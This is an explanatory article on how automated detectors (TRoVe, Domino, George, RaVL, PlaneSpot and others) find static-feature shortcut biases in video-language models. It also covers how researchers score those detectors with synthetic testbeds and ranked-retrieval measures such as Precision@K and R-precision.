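# Testing detectors of static shortcuts in video-language models against known biases

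## Static shortcuts in video-language models and the problem of checking a detector

A video-language model is a machine-learning system that takes video and text as input. For instance, it can pick from a list of actions the one that a clip shows. Such a model can pick correctly by relying on a cue that misleads it on other videos. In *TROVE*, a paper about finding such faults automatically, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025) report that VideoCLIP-XL, released in 2024, tends to label videos of people swinging on something as "climbing tree" when there are trees in view. The model seems to rely on the tree, which looks much the same in every frame, rather than on how the body moves over time, which distinguishes swinging from climbing.

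A static feature is anything visible in a single frame, such as a background, an object or a colour. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, such as foliage in videos of tree climbing. A model has a static feature bias when it has learned to rely on a static feature for a task that requires seeing change over time. The problem can also arise outside video, since temporal vision-language models take any sequence of images together with text. For example, the medical model BioViL-T compares chest X-rays from different dates and judges whether pneumonia is improving or worsening. A medical device visible on one of the X-rays is a static feature and a poor guide to the direction of change.

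Developers can look for these biases by hand, using heat maps that mark the pixels behind each prediction, but the work grows with every frame. This has led to interest in detectors, which are automated methods that take a trained model and a set of labelled examples, called the audit set, and return a list of suspected biases or groups of errors. It is hard to establish how good a detector's list is.

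### How the models put a name to an action

VideoCLIP-XL is a contrastive model, a video descendant of the image model CLIP. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoCLIP-XL*, trained it on more than two million videos with long descriptions. It has two separate networks. A vision encoder turns a video v into a vector f_v, and a text encoder turns a description t into a vector f_t of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, written sim(f_t, f_v), measures how well video and text match. Training takes a batch of videos with their descriptions and lowers, for each description, the quantity

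L = −log [ exp(sim(f_t, f_v⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(f_t, f_v)/τ) ]

where f_v⁺ is the vector of the video that belongs to the description, the sum runs over all videos in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. A twin of this term swaps the roles of video and text. Matching pairs move together in the process and mismatched pairs move apart. (Wang and colleagues add further training tasks to help with long descriptions, but the comparison of vectors stays the same.)

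Classification then needs no further training. Varma and colleagues used Kinetics400, a collection of video clips with 400 action labels. They gave the model eight evenly spaced frames from each clip, which the vision encoder turned into one vector. They also put each label into a set of stock phrases such as "a video of a person doing [label]", ran the phrases through the text encoder and combined the results into one vector per label. The prediction is the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the video's.

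Contrastive training does not require the model to follow movement. The loss rewards any feature that helps match a video to its own description rather than to the others in the batch, so if the clips of people climbing trees are the leafy ones, the model can rely on leaves. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the same tendency across deep learning, where a network trained to discriminate picks up any feature that suffices on its training data. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach. In contrastive models, the class name may also encourage the shortcut. "Climbing tree" contains the word "tree", so its text vector is probably close to that of any video full of trees, whatever the people in it are doing.

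Unlike contrastive models, generative video models take frames and a written question and compose an answer in words, without comparing the video against a table of class vectors. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested the generative model InternVL3 on action recognition by asking "What is the action being performed?" and offering five choices. They found that both kinds of model rely on the background, but generative models do so less. That difference may partly reflect the number of frames, because the contrastive models saw only the middle frame of each video while InternVL3 saw several, and the study also found that extra frames by themselves reduce the bias. The distinction between the two kinds of model matters here because the seven released models on which Varma and colleagues tried their detector are all contrastive, whereas the systems that lead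 video benchmarks in 2026 are generative.

### Correlation, reliance and error

Three claims about the trees are easy to confuse: that they are correlated with the label "climbing tree" in the training data, that the model uses them to decide, and that they cause it to make errors on some class. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that a network may not use a correlation present in its training data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so counting white pixels would have sorted the pictures as well as location did. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The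 network had relied on location alone and made no use of size. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut from the same training data, because it applies the same filters at every position.

So a skewed dataset does not prove that a model trained on it is biased. For this reason, when Varma and colleagues trained models on videos with a planted feature, they tested whether each model had learned the feature and discarded those that had not.

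The same toy experiment also shows that a model can rely on a shortcut without making errors. The network did very well on new pictures with the old layout because location still predicted the right answer. Something similar happens with real videos. Zhou and colleagues found that an action classifier was 49.9% accurate on 50 Kinetics classes when given whole frames, but only 23.5% accurate when given just the people, cut out of their surroundings. Some of that drop may come from removing objects along with the scenery. Still, the surroundings match the action in most Kinetics clips, so a model that relies on them gains more accuracy than it loses.

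A feature is error-inducing if its presence lowers the model's accuracy on some class, so whether a feature is error-inducing depends on both the model and the dataset. If Kinetics400 contained no videos of people swinging near trees, VideoCLIP-XL would still have the same bias, but an audit of its errors on the swinging class would not detect it.

Models also make errors that static bias does not cause. VideoCLIP-XL does badly on Something-Something V2, a dataset of small hand movements designed so that single frames would not reveal the action. The right class is among the model's top five guesses for only 18.1% of the videos. Varma and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness at the task, and their detector returned just 14 suspected biases there. Even when accuracy drops in the presence of a feature, the model may not be using that feature. Clips with trees, for example, might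 tend to show people from further away. Varma and colleagues therefore look for features that contribute to errors and that the model relies on.

### How much of a video task a single frame can carry

Researchers suspected static shortcuts in video long before they had detectors for them. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) recall that a swimming pool in one frame was enough to recognise "diving" in early action datasets. They built a probe to test whether newer tasks had the same weakness. The probe encodes a handful of shuffled frames with a frozen image model, picks one, and answers from that frame alone. It outperformed the full video models of the time on several standard benchmarks.

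Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, reached a similar result by training a model on one randomly chosen frame per video. On DiDeMo, a task of finding the video that fits a written description, the model ranked the right video first for 53.9% of descriptions, against 42.8% for an earlier model trained on 64 frames per video. This shows that a model can do very well on such a task without having learned anything about the order of events. It does not show that one frame is enough to answer the question, because the single-frame model was given 12 frames at test time (32 for longer videos). The advantage disappeared when Lei and colleagues tested retrieval on Something-Something V2, where order matters more, using descriptions that name no objects, like "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it". The single-frame model scored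 42.0%, and a version with a small added network for relating four frames over time scored 77.0%.

Both studies are four years old, and models and benchmarks have changed a good deal since. In the broadest recent check, *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They sampled up to about 300 questions from each, and their usual reference was the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. They then gave the model less information.

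A single frame is no longer enough in most cases. Of the 78 benchmarks on which Song and colleagues could make the full comparison, one frame came within five percentage points of the reference on only 8. Much of the single-frame score also did not depend on the picture, since giving a model one frame beat giving it the question and answer options alone by a median of just 3.3 points. A high single-frame score can therefore come from a clue in the wording as easily as from a tree in the background.

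Song and colleagues also tested frame order by shuffling the 32 frames, which destroys the sequence of events but keeps every static feature. Across 51 benchmarks, the models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy, but the results varied widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost no accuracy on Video-MME, a popular general benchmark, but kept only 48% on TVBench, which was built to test temporal understanding. On 6 of the 15 benchmarks described in their papers as tests of temporal reasoning, models kept more than 90% of their accuracy. Seven of those 15 had withstood the audit's earlier attacks, and on 6 of these 7 the models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy.

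Not all of this counts against the models. Many video questions ask what an object is or what a sign says, and shuffling the frames should not lower accuracy on those. The strongest models can also answer questions without the easy cues. Song and colleagues used smaller models to filter out questions that those models could solve from text, one frame or shuffled frames, then assembled 840 of the hardest that remained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% of them correctly with tools for inspecting the video, and 18.7% from the text alone. Human volunteers answered 55.0% correctly.

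The audit examines benchmarks, so it can show which shortcuts they make possible. Finding out whether a particular model uses one, and which feature it relies on, requires testing the model.

### The missing answer key

The detector that Varma and colleagues built returned 104 suspected biases when run on VideoCLIP-XL and Kinetics400, but there is no list of the model's real biases to check them against. The tree bias arose unintentionally while VideoCLIP-XL was trained on many videos that no one has catalogued for such associations. Kinetics400 does not record which frames contain trees, and a tree may be in view for only part of a clip. Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which suspected biases are real because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, test data drawn in the same way as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution when both give the right answers.

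An engineer could test the 104 reports one at a time, as Varma and colleagues did for the trees with the help of an object-recognition program. With enough time, this exposes the false alarms, meaning reported biases that the model does not have. It cannot expose the biases that the detector missed, since those are not on the list. It also doesn't help much in choosing between two detectors. If one returns 104 suspected biases and another returns 40, the shorter list may come from a method that raises fewer false alarms or from one that misses more biases.

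The usual remedy is to build models whose bias is known from the start. Researchers either plant a feature in the training data so that it appears in most examples of one class and few of the others, or select a skewed subset of data in which people have already labelled the features. They train a model on this data, then verify that it relies on the feature and that the feature causes errors on some class, because, as the stars and moons show, the correlation alone doesn't ensure either. Each model that passes goes into a testbed, along with its data and a ground-truth annotation that records the biased feature and the class on which it causes errors. The detector receives the model and the audit set but not the annotation, and the researchers score it by whether it finds the recorded feature. The testbed that Varma and colleagues built this way holds 101 video models, all trained on short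 sequences of a blue circle moving across a black background, with something red as the planted feature.

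## How the detectors find and rank features

A detector has to give developers something they can use, such as "trees, in videos of swinging", even though nobody has labelled the trees in the audit set. Most detectors do this by turning each example into a vector, grouping similar vectors, and ranking the groups by how badly the model does on them. They differ mainly in which network produces the vectors and how they rank the groups.

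TRoVe, by Varma and colleagues, is the only one of the seven detectors in this section designed to audit a trained video model. Five of the others audit image models, and the last, Confidence, comes from a method for training video models.

### From videos to candidate features

TRoVe first splits every sequence in the audit set into frames. A video model takes a sequence of frames as input, so TRoVe repeats each frame to make a clip of the usual length. If the model takes eight frames, each frame becomes a clip of eight identical frames. The model's vision encoder then turns this clip into a vector, which can only reflect static content because nothing in the clip moves.

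TRoVe then groups the vectors by spherical K-means. The algorithm starts with K directions and assigns each vector to the direction closest to it in angle. It then moves each direction to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm ignores the vectors' lengths, which suits a contrastive model because it also classifies by angle alone.

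Nobody knows in advance how many features there are, so TRoVe tries several values of K and keeps the one with the highest Silhouette score. For each frame, let a be its average distance to the other frames in its cluster and b its average distance to the frames of the nearest other cluster. The frame's Silhouette value is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 for a frame well inside its own cluster and negative for a frame closer to another cluster. The score for a given K is the average over all frames. Varma and colleagues based the range of K on the number of labels, trying 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 clusters for the 400 actions of Kinetics400, and every number from 4 to 11 for the two-label chest X-ray task.

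Each cluster is a candidate feature, but a person has to look at its frames to name it, for example by noticing that they all show trees. Clustering can only separate frames that the encoder represents differently. This limitation matters less here because a model can hardly rely on a feature that its vectors don't encode. However, an encoded feature may still not get its own cluster, for instance if something larger in the frame dominates the vector.

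### The two TRoVe scores

TRoVe scores each cluster C once for every label y found among the sequences with a frame in C. The error contribution score is a difference between two accuracies:

ECS(C, y) = accuracy on y without C − accuracy on y with C

Both accuracies cover only sequences whose true label is y. A sequence counts as "with C" if at least one of its frames is in the cluster, so a tree that appears briefly counts as much as one that is always in view. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a large positive value means that the model does much worse on class y when the feature is present. TRoVe pairs each feature with the class whose accuracy drops, so for VideoCLIP-XL it pairs trees with "swinging on something" rather than "climbing tree".

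Since a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, the static bias score is meant to test for reliance. TRoVe takes the frames in C that come from misclassified sequences of class y, a set called C_wrong. It freezes each of these frames, runs the frozen clip through the model, and reads off the probability of the same wrong label, ŷ, that the model gave to the full sequence. The score is the average of these probabilities:

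SBS(C, y) = (1 / |C_wrong|) × Σ softmax(F([I, I, …, I]))_ŷ

The sum runs over the frames I in C_wrong. F gives the model's raw score for every label, softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the probability of ŷ. The result lies between 0 and 1. Varma and colleagues reason that the task requires seeing change over time, so a frozen clip should not support a confident answer. If the model mislabelled the original clip "climbing tree" and confidently gives a frozen clip of the tree the same label, the mistake did not depend on the movement.

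This reasoning requires probabilities that match how often the model is right. Many networks are overconfident, and an overconfident model would get a high static bias score on almost any cluster. A contrastive model can have the opposite problem. Its raw scores are cosines between −1 and 1, and without rescaling, softmax would spread the probability almost evenly over 400 labels. Varma and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax and keeps the labels in the same order. T is usually fitted on labelled examples so that, for example, the model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. Raw scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the top label a probability of 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.71 when T is 2.

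TRoVe adds each cluster's error contribution score (ECS) and static bias score (SBS), then returns the clusters for each label ranked by this sum. On released models, Varma and colleagues also removed weak candidates using cut-offs of 0.1 for the ECS and chance level for the SBS. Chance is 0.5 with the two X-ray labels but only 0.0025 with the 400 actions, which is a very low threshold.

### A worked example

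Suppose a model judges which way a blue circle is moving and has learned to associate red backgrounds with "moving south". The audit set contains 120 sequences of circles moving west, each five frames long. In 20 of them, three of the frames have a red background, and all these frames fall into one cluster. The model gets 6 of the 20 right (an accuracy of 0.30) and 90 of the other 100 (an accuracy of 0.90). The error contribution score is 0.60.

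The model labelled all 14 misclassified red sequences "moving south". Each has three red frames, which adds 42 frames to C_wrong. When TRoVe freezes each of these frames, the model gives "moving south" an average probability of 0.85. The TRoVe score is therefore 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.45. The table compares the red cluster with two others from the same invented model.

| Cluster, for the class "moving west" | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | ECS | SBS | Total |
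|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red background | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Black background, circle in the upper half | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Black background, circle close to the left edge | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The upper-half cluster is harmless. Accuracy is the same with and without it, and on a frozen frame the model scores close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions. The left-edge cluster is associated with errors, perhaps because a circle near the edge has little room to move west. But a frozen frame from this cluster doesn't lead the model to any particular answer, so something other than a static shortcut probably causes the errors.

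A drawback of adding the scores is that a high one can make up for a low one. A cluster with an error contribution of 0.60 and a static bias score of 0.25, the guessing level, totals 0.85. So does a cluster with an error contribution of zero and a static bias score of 0.85, even though it does not lower the class's accuracy. Both would outrank a moderate but real bias with scores of 0.30 and 0.50. On their synthetic models, Varma and colleagues found that the sum worked much better than the static bias score alone. They did not test the error contribution score alone, reasoning that it would not single out static features, so the experiment does not show how much the static bias score adds.

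The error contribution score also does not account for sample size. If only 2 of the 120 sequences had red frames and the model got both wrong, the score would be higher than if 20 had red frames and the model got 14 wrong, though the evidence would be much weaker. On Kinetics400, with at least 800 clusters and 400 labels, many cluster-label pairs are likely to contain only a few clips.

### Detectors that sort whole examples

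Before TRoVe, most work on finding systematic errors dealt with single images. The three methods that Varma and colleagues adapted from this work (George, Distilling Failures and Domino) all represent each example as one vector, but they differ in which network produces it.

George, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), uses the audited model itself to look for important subgroups hidden within a class. For example, some photographs in a class of benign skin lesions contain a brightly coloured patch. George takes the images of one class at a time and represents each by its activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer. If the classifier is more accurate on one subgroup than another, that layer must separate them to some degree, because the classifier's answer depends only on those activations.

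George usually compresses these activations with UMAP, which maps points into a few dimensions while keeping near neighbours close. It then clusters the result. Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary K-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small groups, which are frequently the ones the classifier handles badly. Their procedure therefore chooses a number of clusters by Silhouette score, splits the data more finely to find small groups, and filters out the new clusters that look spurious.

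The aim was repair. George retrains the classifier so that its average loss on the worst cluster is as low as possible:

minimise over the model's parameters: max over clusters c of (average loss on c)

George needs no list of biases, but using it as a detector requires adding a ranking of its clusters, most obviously from highest to lowest error rate.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) take their vectors from CLIP, which was not trained on the task, rather than from the model itself. They do this because a network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the rare cases. If the training set contains only a few older women, their vectors may be quite unlike those of older women the network has never seen.

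Their method, which Varma and colleagues call Distilling Failures, does not cluster anything. For each class, it trains a linear support vector machine to predict from an image's CLIP vector whether the audited model classified the image correctly. The machine finds a flat boundary between right and wrong answers by minimising

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − t_i (w·x_i + b))

Here x_i is the vector of image i, and t_i is +1 if the model got the image right and −1 if not. The vector w and the number b define the boundary. The first term favours a wide gap between the two sides, the second penalises images that are on the wrong side or too close to the boundary, and C (a number here, not a cluster) sets the balance between the terms. Jain and colleagues choose C by cross-validation and give the rarer outcome extra weight, so that the machine can't do well just by predicting "right" every time.

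The support vector machine ranks images by the decision value h(x) = w·x + b, which is proportional to an image's distance from the boundary. The images with the most negative values are the most typical errors. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using a dataset in which most of the old faces were men and most of the young ones women. For the class "old", the support vector machine put women at the error end and men at the other. A flat boundary cannot easily fit unrelated errors, so the images at the error end tend to have something in common. The machine's accuracy on held-out images also indicates whether the errors follow a pattern, which is useful when a class has no bias to find. However, the method finds only one direction per class, so it will probably blend two unrelated failures in the same class.

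Domino also begins with vectors from CLIP, or from a similar model trained on medical data and reports. In *DOMINO*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) wanted groups of examples that are alike in both appearance and kind of error. They first considered a simpler method, which was to append the tested model's loss on each example to that example's vector and cluster as usual. This often failed to find the errors, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the one extra number.

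Domino instead fits what they call an error-aware mixture model. The mixture model treats each example as if it had first been assigned to a hidden group, or slice, which then determined three things independently: the example's vector z, its true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. Within a slice, the vectors follow a normal distribution, while the labels and the predictions each have their own set of class probabilities. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that maximise the log-likelihood

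ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

where i runs over the examples, j over the slices, and P(S_j) is the share of examples in slice j. The exponent γ controls how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. With γ at zero, the method would ignore errors and cluster by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, which pulls misclassified examples away from correctly classified ones that look much the same. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

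Domino first reduces long vectors to 128 dimensions by principal component analysis, then fits 25 slices. It fits them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to match. At the start, each slice consists almost entirely of examples with one combination of true and predicted label. A task with two labels has only four such combinations, so 25 slices can cover them all, but a task with 400 actions has 160,000.

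Many of the 25 slices will contain mostly correct predictions. To find the others, Domino ranks slices by the gap between their label probabilities p and their prediction probabilities p̂, summed over classes: Σ_k |p̂_k − p_k|. If 90% of the circles in a slice move west and 10% south, but the model predicts west for 20% and south for 80%, the gap is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Opposite errors cancel out, so if half the circles moved west and half south, and the model reversed every one, the gap would be zero. The starting slices make such a mixture less likely because they separate different kinds of error.

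Because CLIP places text and images in the same space, Domino and Distilling Failures can also describe what they find. Domino averages the vectors in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to the result. Distilling Failures subtracts the vector of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from those of more specific captions, then picks the caption whose difference points furthest towards the errors.

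Eyuboglu and colleagues compared vectors from CLIP with those from the audited classifier. CLIP did better on photographs overall, but its lead was much smaller when the classifier's fault was reliance on a correlated feature. Their explanation is that a classifier that relies on a feature probably carries information about it in its activations. Static shortcuts are faults of this kind, so the comparison gives some support to TRoVe's use of the model's own encoder, although it used only still images.

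### Ranking frames by confidence

The Confidence baseline takes its idea from Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*. They wanted to train video models that resist static cues, and needed a supply of frames that would mislead a model. They trained a separate image network to name the action from one random frame of each video. Since a single frame contains no movement, the network can learn only static cues. Each frame z then gets the score

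p(z) = max_k P(k | z)

which is the probability of whichever action k the network thinks most likely. Frames above a chosen percentile go into a bank. During training, Li and colleagues blend frames from this bank into videos as a motionless overlay and leave the videos' labels unchanged, so that the video model learns to disregard what the overlay shows.

Varma and colleagues kept only the ranking rule. Their baseline ranks the frames of the audit set by highest single-frame confidence, without grouping them. Like TRoVe, it assumes that a confident answer from a still frame indicates a static cue, but it ignores whether the answer is right. A model may confidently answer "golf swinging" from a frame of a golf course, and the baseline would rank that frame highly even though the answer is correct for most golf videos. The static bias score avoids this by using only the probability of the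 wrong label on misclassified sequences.

In its original form, the score is also limited as an audit because a separate network computes it. It shows which static cues in the training data are enough to predict the label, but a given video model may not use all of them.

### RaVL and its image regions

A frame contains much besides the feature that causes the error. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by most of the same team, therefore examines regions within each picture. It audits contrastive image models that have been fine-tuned on a specialised dataset. RaVL cuts each picture into regions, either by dividing it into equal parts or by using a network that proposes likely objects. The model's own encoder produces a vector for each region, and the model classifies every region as well as the whole picture. RaVL then groups the region vectors with K-Medoids,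 which is similar to K-means but uses an actual data point (the medoid) as the centre of each cluster. The Silhouette score again determines the number of clusters.

Suppose a model has learned to associate flowers with butterflies, and the audit set includes 100 photographs of beetles. The model correctly classifies 90% of the 80 photographs without flowers, but only 30% of the 20 with flowers. It mislabels the other 14 photographs with flowers as "butterfly".

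RaVL first checks whether the flowers are causing the errors. For each of the 14 pictures, it finds the region that scores highest for "butterfly". The cluster influence score is the share of pictures in which that region belongs to the flower cluster. If that is true of 10 of the 14 pictures, the score is 0.71. RaVL computes this score for every class on which accuracy is lower with the cluster than without it, and keeps the highest value. It discards the cluster if that value is below 0.25.

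The clusters that remain go in order of their performance gap. For one class y, this is

G(C, y) = w × (accuracy with C − accuracy without C)

with w = 2 × min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of pictures of class y with and without the feature. For the beetles, w is 2 × 20 / 100 = 0.4, and the gap is 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.90) = −0.24. RaVL drops the minus sign and adds up the gaps over all classes.

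RaVL's weight w corrects for small numbers, but TRoVe has no such correction. If flowers appeared in only 2 of the 100 beetle pictures and the accuracies stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 0.024, while TRoVe's error contribution score would still be 0.60. RaVL also counts differences in either direction, because Varma and colleagues wanted to find learned correlations, and a correlation that hurts one class often helps another. Flowers make butterflies easier to recognise, so that difference adds to the flower cluster's total. The butterfly itself also makes butterflies easier to recognise, and only the influence score can keep it off the list.

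The influence score and the static bias score both test whether a feature leads to the wrong label, but only the influence score compares the feature with other regions of the same picture. It requires the flower to predict "butterfly" more strongly than any other region does. The static bias score for the tree cluster would stay the same even if the model were just as confident of "climbing tree" when given a frozen frame of the same clip without a tree.

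### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that designers of detectors had worked hard on choosing vectors and clustering methods but had paid little attention to the number of dimensions. Clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, so their detector, PlaneSpot, reduces each image to a point in two dimensions.

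PlaneSpot takes the images of one class and, like George, uses their activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer. A program called scvis reduces these activations to two coordinates. Biologists first used scvis to identify cell types, which also requires finding small groups among points with many dimensions. PlaneSpot rescales the coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried a similar approach without success when they appended a loss value to a long vector, but the extra number has much more influence when there are only two other coordinates.

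A Gaussian mixture model then groups the points. PlaneSpot chooses the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group of 20 images with 14 errors scores 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, while a group of 4 images that are all wrong scores 1.0 × 4 = 4. A large, fairly consistent failure therefore ranks above a small one that may be due to chance.

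People can also inspect a map visually. Plumb and colleagues found that some blindspots documented in earlier work appeared on such maps as tiny or oddly shaped clusters, which a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss but a person might notice.

### What each detector returns

| Detector | What gets a vector | Source of the vectors | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRoVe | Single frame, repeated | Audited model | Ranked clusters of frames for each class |
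| Confidence | Nothing (it uses class probabilities) | None | One ranked list of frames |
| George | Whole example | Audited model | Groups of examples within each class |
| Distilling Failures | Whole example | CLIP | For each class, examples ranked by how typical an error they are, with captions |
| Domino | Whole example | CLIP or a medical equivalent | Ranked groups of examples, with phrases |
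| RaVL | Image region | Audited model | Ranked clusters of regions |
| PlaneSpot | Whole image | Audited model | Ranked groups of images for each class |

These differences matter because a test compares the output with a ground-truth annotation, which may label a different kind of item. The annotations for the 101 synthetic video models identify individual frames. TRoVe and Confidence return frames, so their lists are simple to check. George, Distilling Failures and Domino rank whole sequences, so Varma and colleagues turned each ranking into a list of frames by listing the first sequence's frames in chronological order, then the second's, and so on.

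This conversion can make a correct finding look poor. Suppose a method ranks the right sequence first, and two of that sequence's ten frames are red. Only two of the first ten frames on the list then show the planted feature, so the method scores 20% on a measure based on those ten. An experimenter could avoid this by running Domino or Distilling Failures with each frame as a separate example. Varma and colleagues did the equivalent for still images in the RaVL study, where they gave the older methods the same regions as RaVL. In the TRoVe study, however, they attribute the older methods' weak results to being unable to pick out the right frames within a sequence. That comparison therefore partly measures the size of the unit each method received.

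The form of the output also limits what a test can measure. RaVL's evaluation takes only the top cluster, ranks its regions by closeness to the medoid, and counts how many of the first few contain the planted feature. This kind of ranked list can show that a method found the feature, but not how many of the affected images it found. PlaneSpot's groups have definite members, so an experimenter who knows every image in a true blindspot can also measure how much of that blindspot the groups cover.

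## How a detector's output is scored

Researchers score a detector by comparing its list with the ground-truth annotation. For ranked lists, they borrow from search-engine research, where a common approach is to count how many of the top results are relevant to a query. Here, a frame or image is relevant if it shows the feature recorded in the annotation.

### Precision@K and R-precision

Precision@K is the share of the top K items that show the known feature:

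Precision@K = (number of the top K items that show the feature) / K

A model that judges which way a circle is moving might rely on red backgrounds, which cause errors on the class "moving west". Its audit set contains 2,000 frames, 400 of them red. A detector ranks the frames for "moving west", and 9 of its top 10 are red, so its Precision@10 is 0.90. In the TRoVe study, Varma and colleagues report Precision@K for K = 10, 25 and 100. They reason that if nearly all the top frames show the same thing, a person can recognise the bias by looking at them.

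R-precision is precision at K with K set to R, the number of items in the audit set that show the feature. The example has 400 red frames, and 300 of the detector's top 400 frames are red, so its R-precision is 300/400 = 0.75. Its recall at K = 400 is also 0.75, because it has found 300 of the 400 red frames.

*Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a chapter of a 2008 information retrieval textbook, explains the trade-off between the two measures. Precision@K is simple and requires no count of the relevant items, but it is unstable and does not average well. If an audit set had only 40 red frames, even a perfect detector would have a Precision@100 of 0.40. Average Precision@K over many audit sets therefore partly reflects how common the feature is in each. A perfect detector has an R-precision of 1 regardless of how common the feature is.

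R-precision, however, does not depend on the order of the top R items. A list with 100 irrelevant frames followed by 300 red ones would also score 0.75, although its Precision@10 would be zero. Average precision takes order into account by averaging the precision at each position where a relevant item appears. If a list's three relevant items are in places 1, 2 and 5, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87, compared with 0.48 if they are in places 3, 4 and 5. Varma and colleagues do not report average precision, but Precision@10 and R-precision together give some of the same information.

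### What counts as better than chance

The random baseline in the TRoVe study pools the frames of all sequences and shuffles them, so its expected precision at any K is the share of frames that show the feature. In the example this is 400/2,000 = 0.20. If the same 400 red frames were in an audit set of 8,000, the baseline would be 0.05, and a detector that scored 0.20 would do four times as well as chance instead of no better. The baseline can also vary within a single testbed. In the RaVL study by Varma and colleagues, random ranking had a mean Precision@10 of 21.2% over all 654 models, but 12.5% over the 168 with the strongest correlations.

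Chance also affects the score more when the list is short. If 20% of frames are red, about one in eight random lists of ten would contain four or more red frames, so a single score of 0.40 is weak evidence that a detector works.

Random ranking is also a low bar because the known feature causes errors, which makes it more common among misclassified examples. In the invented model from the previous section, 10% of the frames of circles moving west were red, but 42 of the 120 frames in misclassified sequences were. Shuffling those 120 frames would give an expected precision of 0.35 without any attempt to find what the errors have in common.

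Eyuboglu and colleagues included a similar baseline, which sorts examples only by their true and predicted labels. This baseline outperformed Domino's mixture model when the planted fault was a correlation in photographs. The TRoVe comparison has no such baseline, so it does not show how much of each detector's lead over chance comes merely from picking out errors.

A detector that returns several groups has more chances to be right. Eyuboglu and colleagues compute Precision@10 for every group and keep the score of the one that best matches the known slice. Extra wrong groups therefore never lower the score, and they can raise it. If a detector returned 25 random groups of ten images from a large audit set in which 20% of images showed the feature, the best group would contain at least five such images 57% of the time.

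### Faults that precision does not register

Varma and colleagues score only TRoVe's list for the class named in the annotation. This avoids the problem of picking the best of several groups, but it does not test whether the detector can identify the class the feature affects, and false alarms in the lists for other classes do not lower the score. A developer with an unfamiliar model would have to read all the lists.

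Precision@K also does not show whether a detector has missed a second bias. If the model in the example relied on a green rectangle as well, the detector's Precision@10 would be 0.90 even if no green rectangle appeared in its list. A detector that ranked frames with the rectangle first would have found a real bias but would score zero because the annotation did not record it.

The TRoVe testbed also can't measure false alarms on unbiased models, because it contains none. A detector that reported "red" whenever it saw red frames, without running the model, would get a perfect score. Detecting this flaw would require models trained on data in which red frames were equally common in every class. The natural score on those models would be the number of biases reported per model, since there would be no correct feature to find.

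A detector can also get a perfect score by finding only a narrow subset of the frames that have the feature. If its top 100 frames are all red but also all show the circle near the upper edge, its Precision@100 is 1.0, although a person might conclude that the circle's position matters. Plumb and colleagues point to examples of this in the Domino study. For a slice defined as people wearing glasses, Domino returned men wearing glasses, and for smiling people it returned smiling women. A user could wrongly infer that the classifier had a gender bias. R-precision partly guards against this because it scores the top 400 frames, which a group of 100 cannot fill, but the next groups in the list may supply the remaining red frames.

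### Comparing groups with known blindspots

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to test detectors that return groups with definite members. SpotCheck uses image classifiers trained on computer-drawn shapes, and the researchers know every blindspot in each classifier.

Plumb and colleagues explain why it is misleading to score detectors by the size or error rate of the groups they return, as some earlier studies had done. A random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but need not have anything in common. Even a group with a clear theme can be misleading. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, and a detector returns only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. Someone looking at that group could wrongly conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

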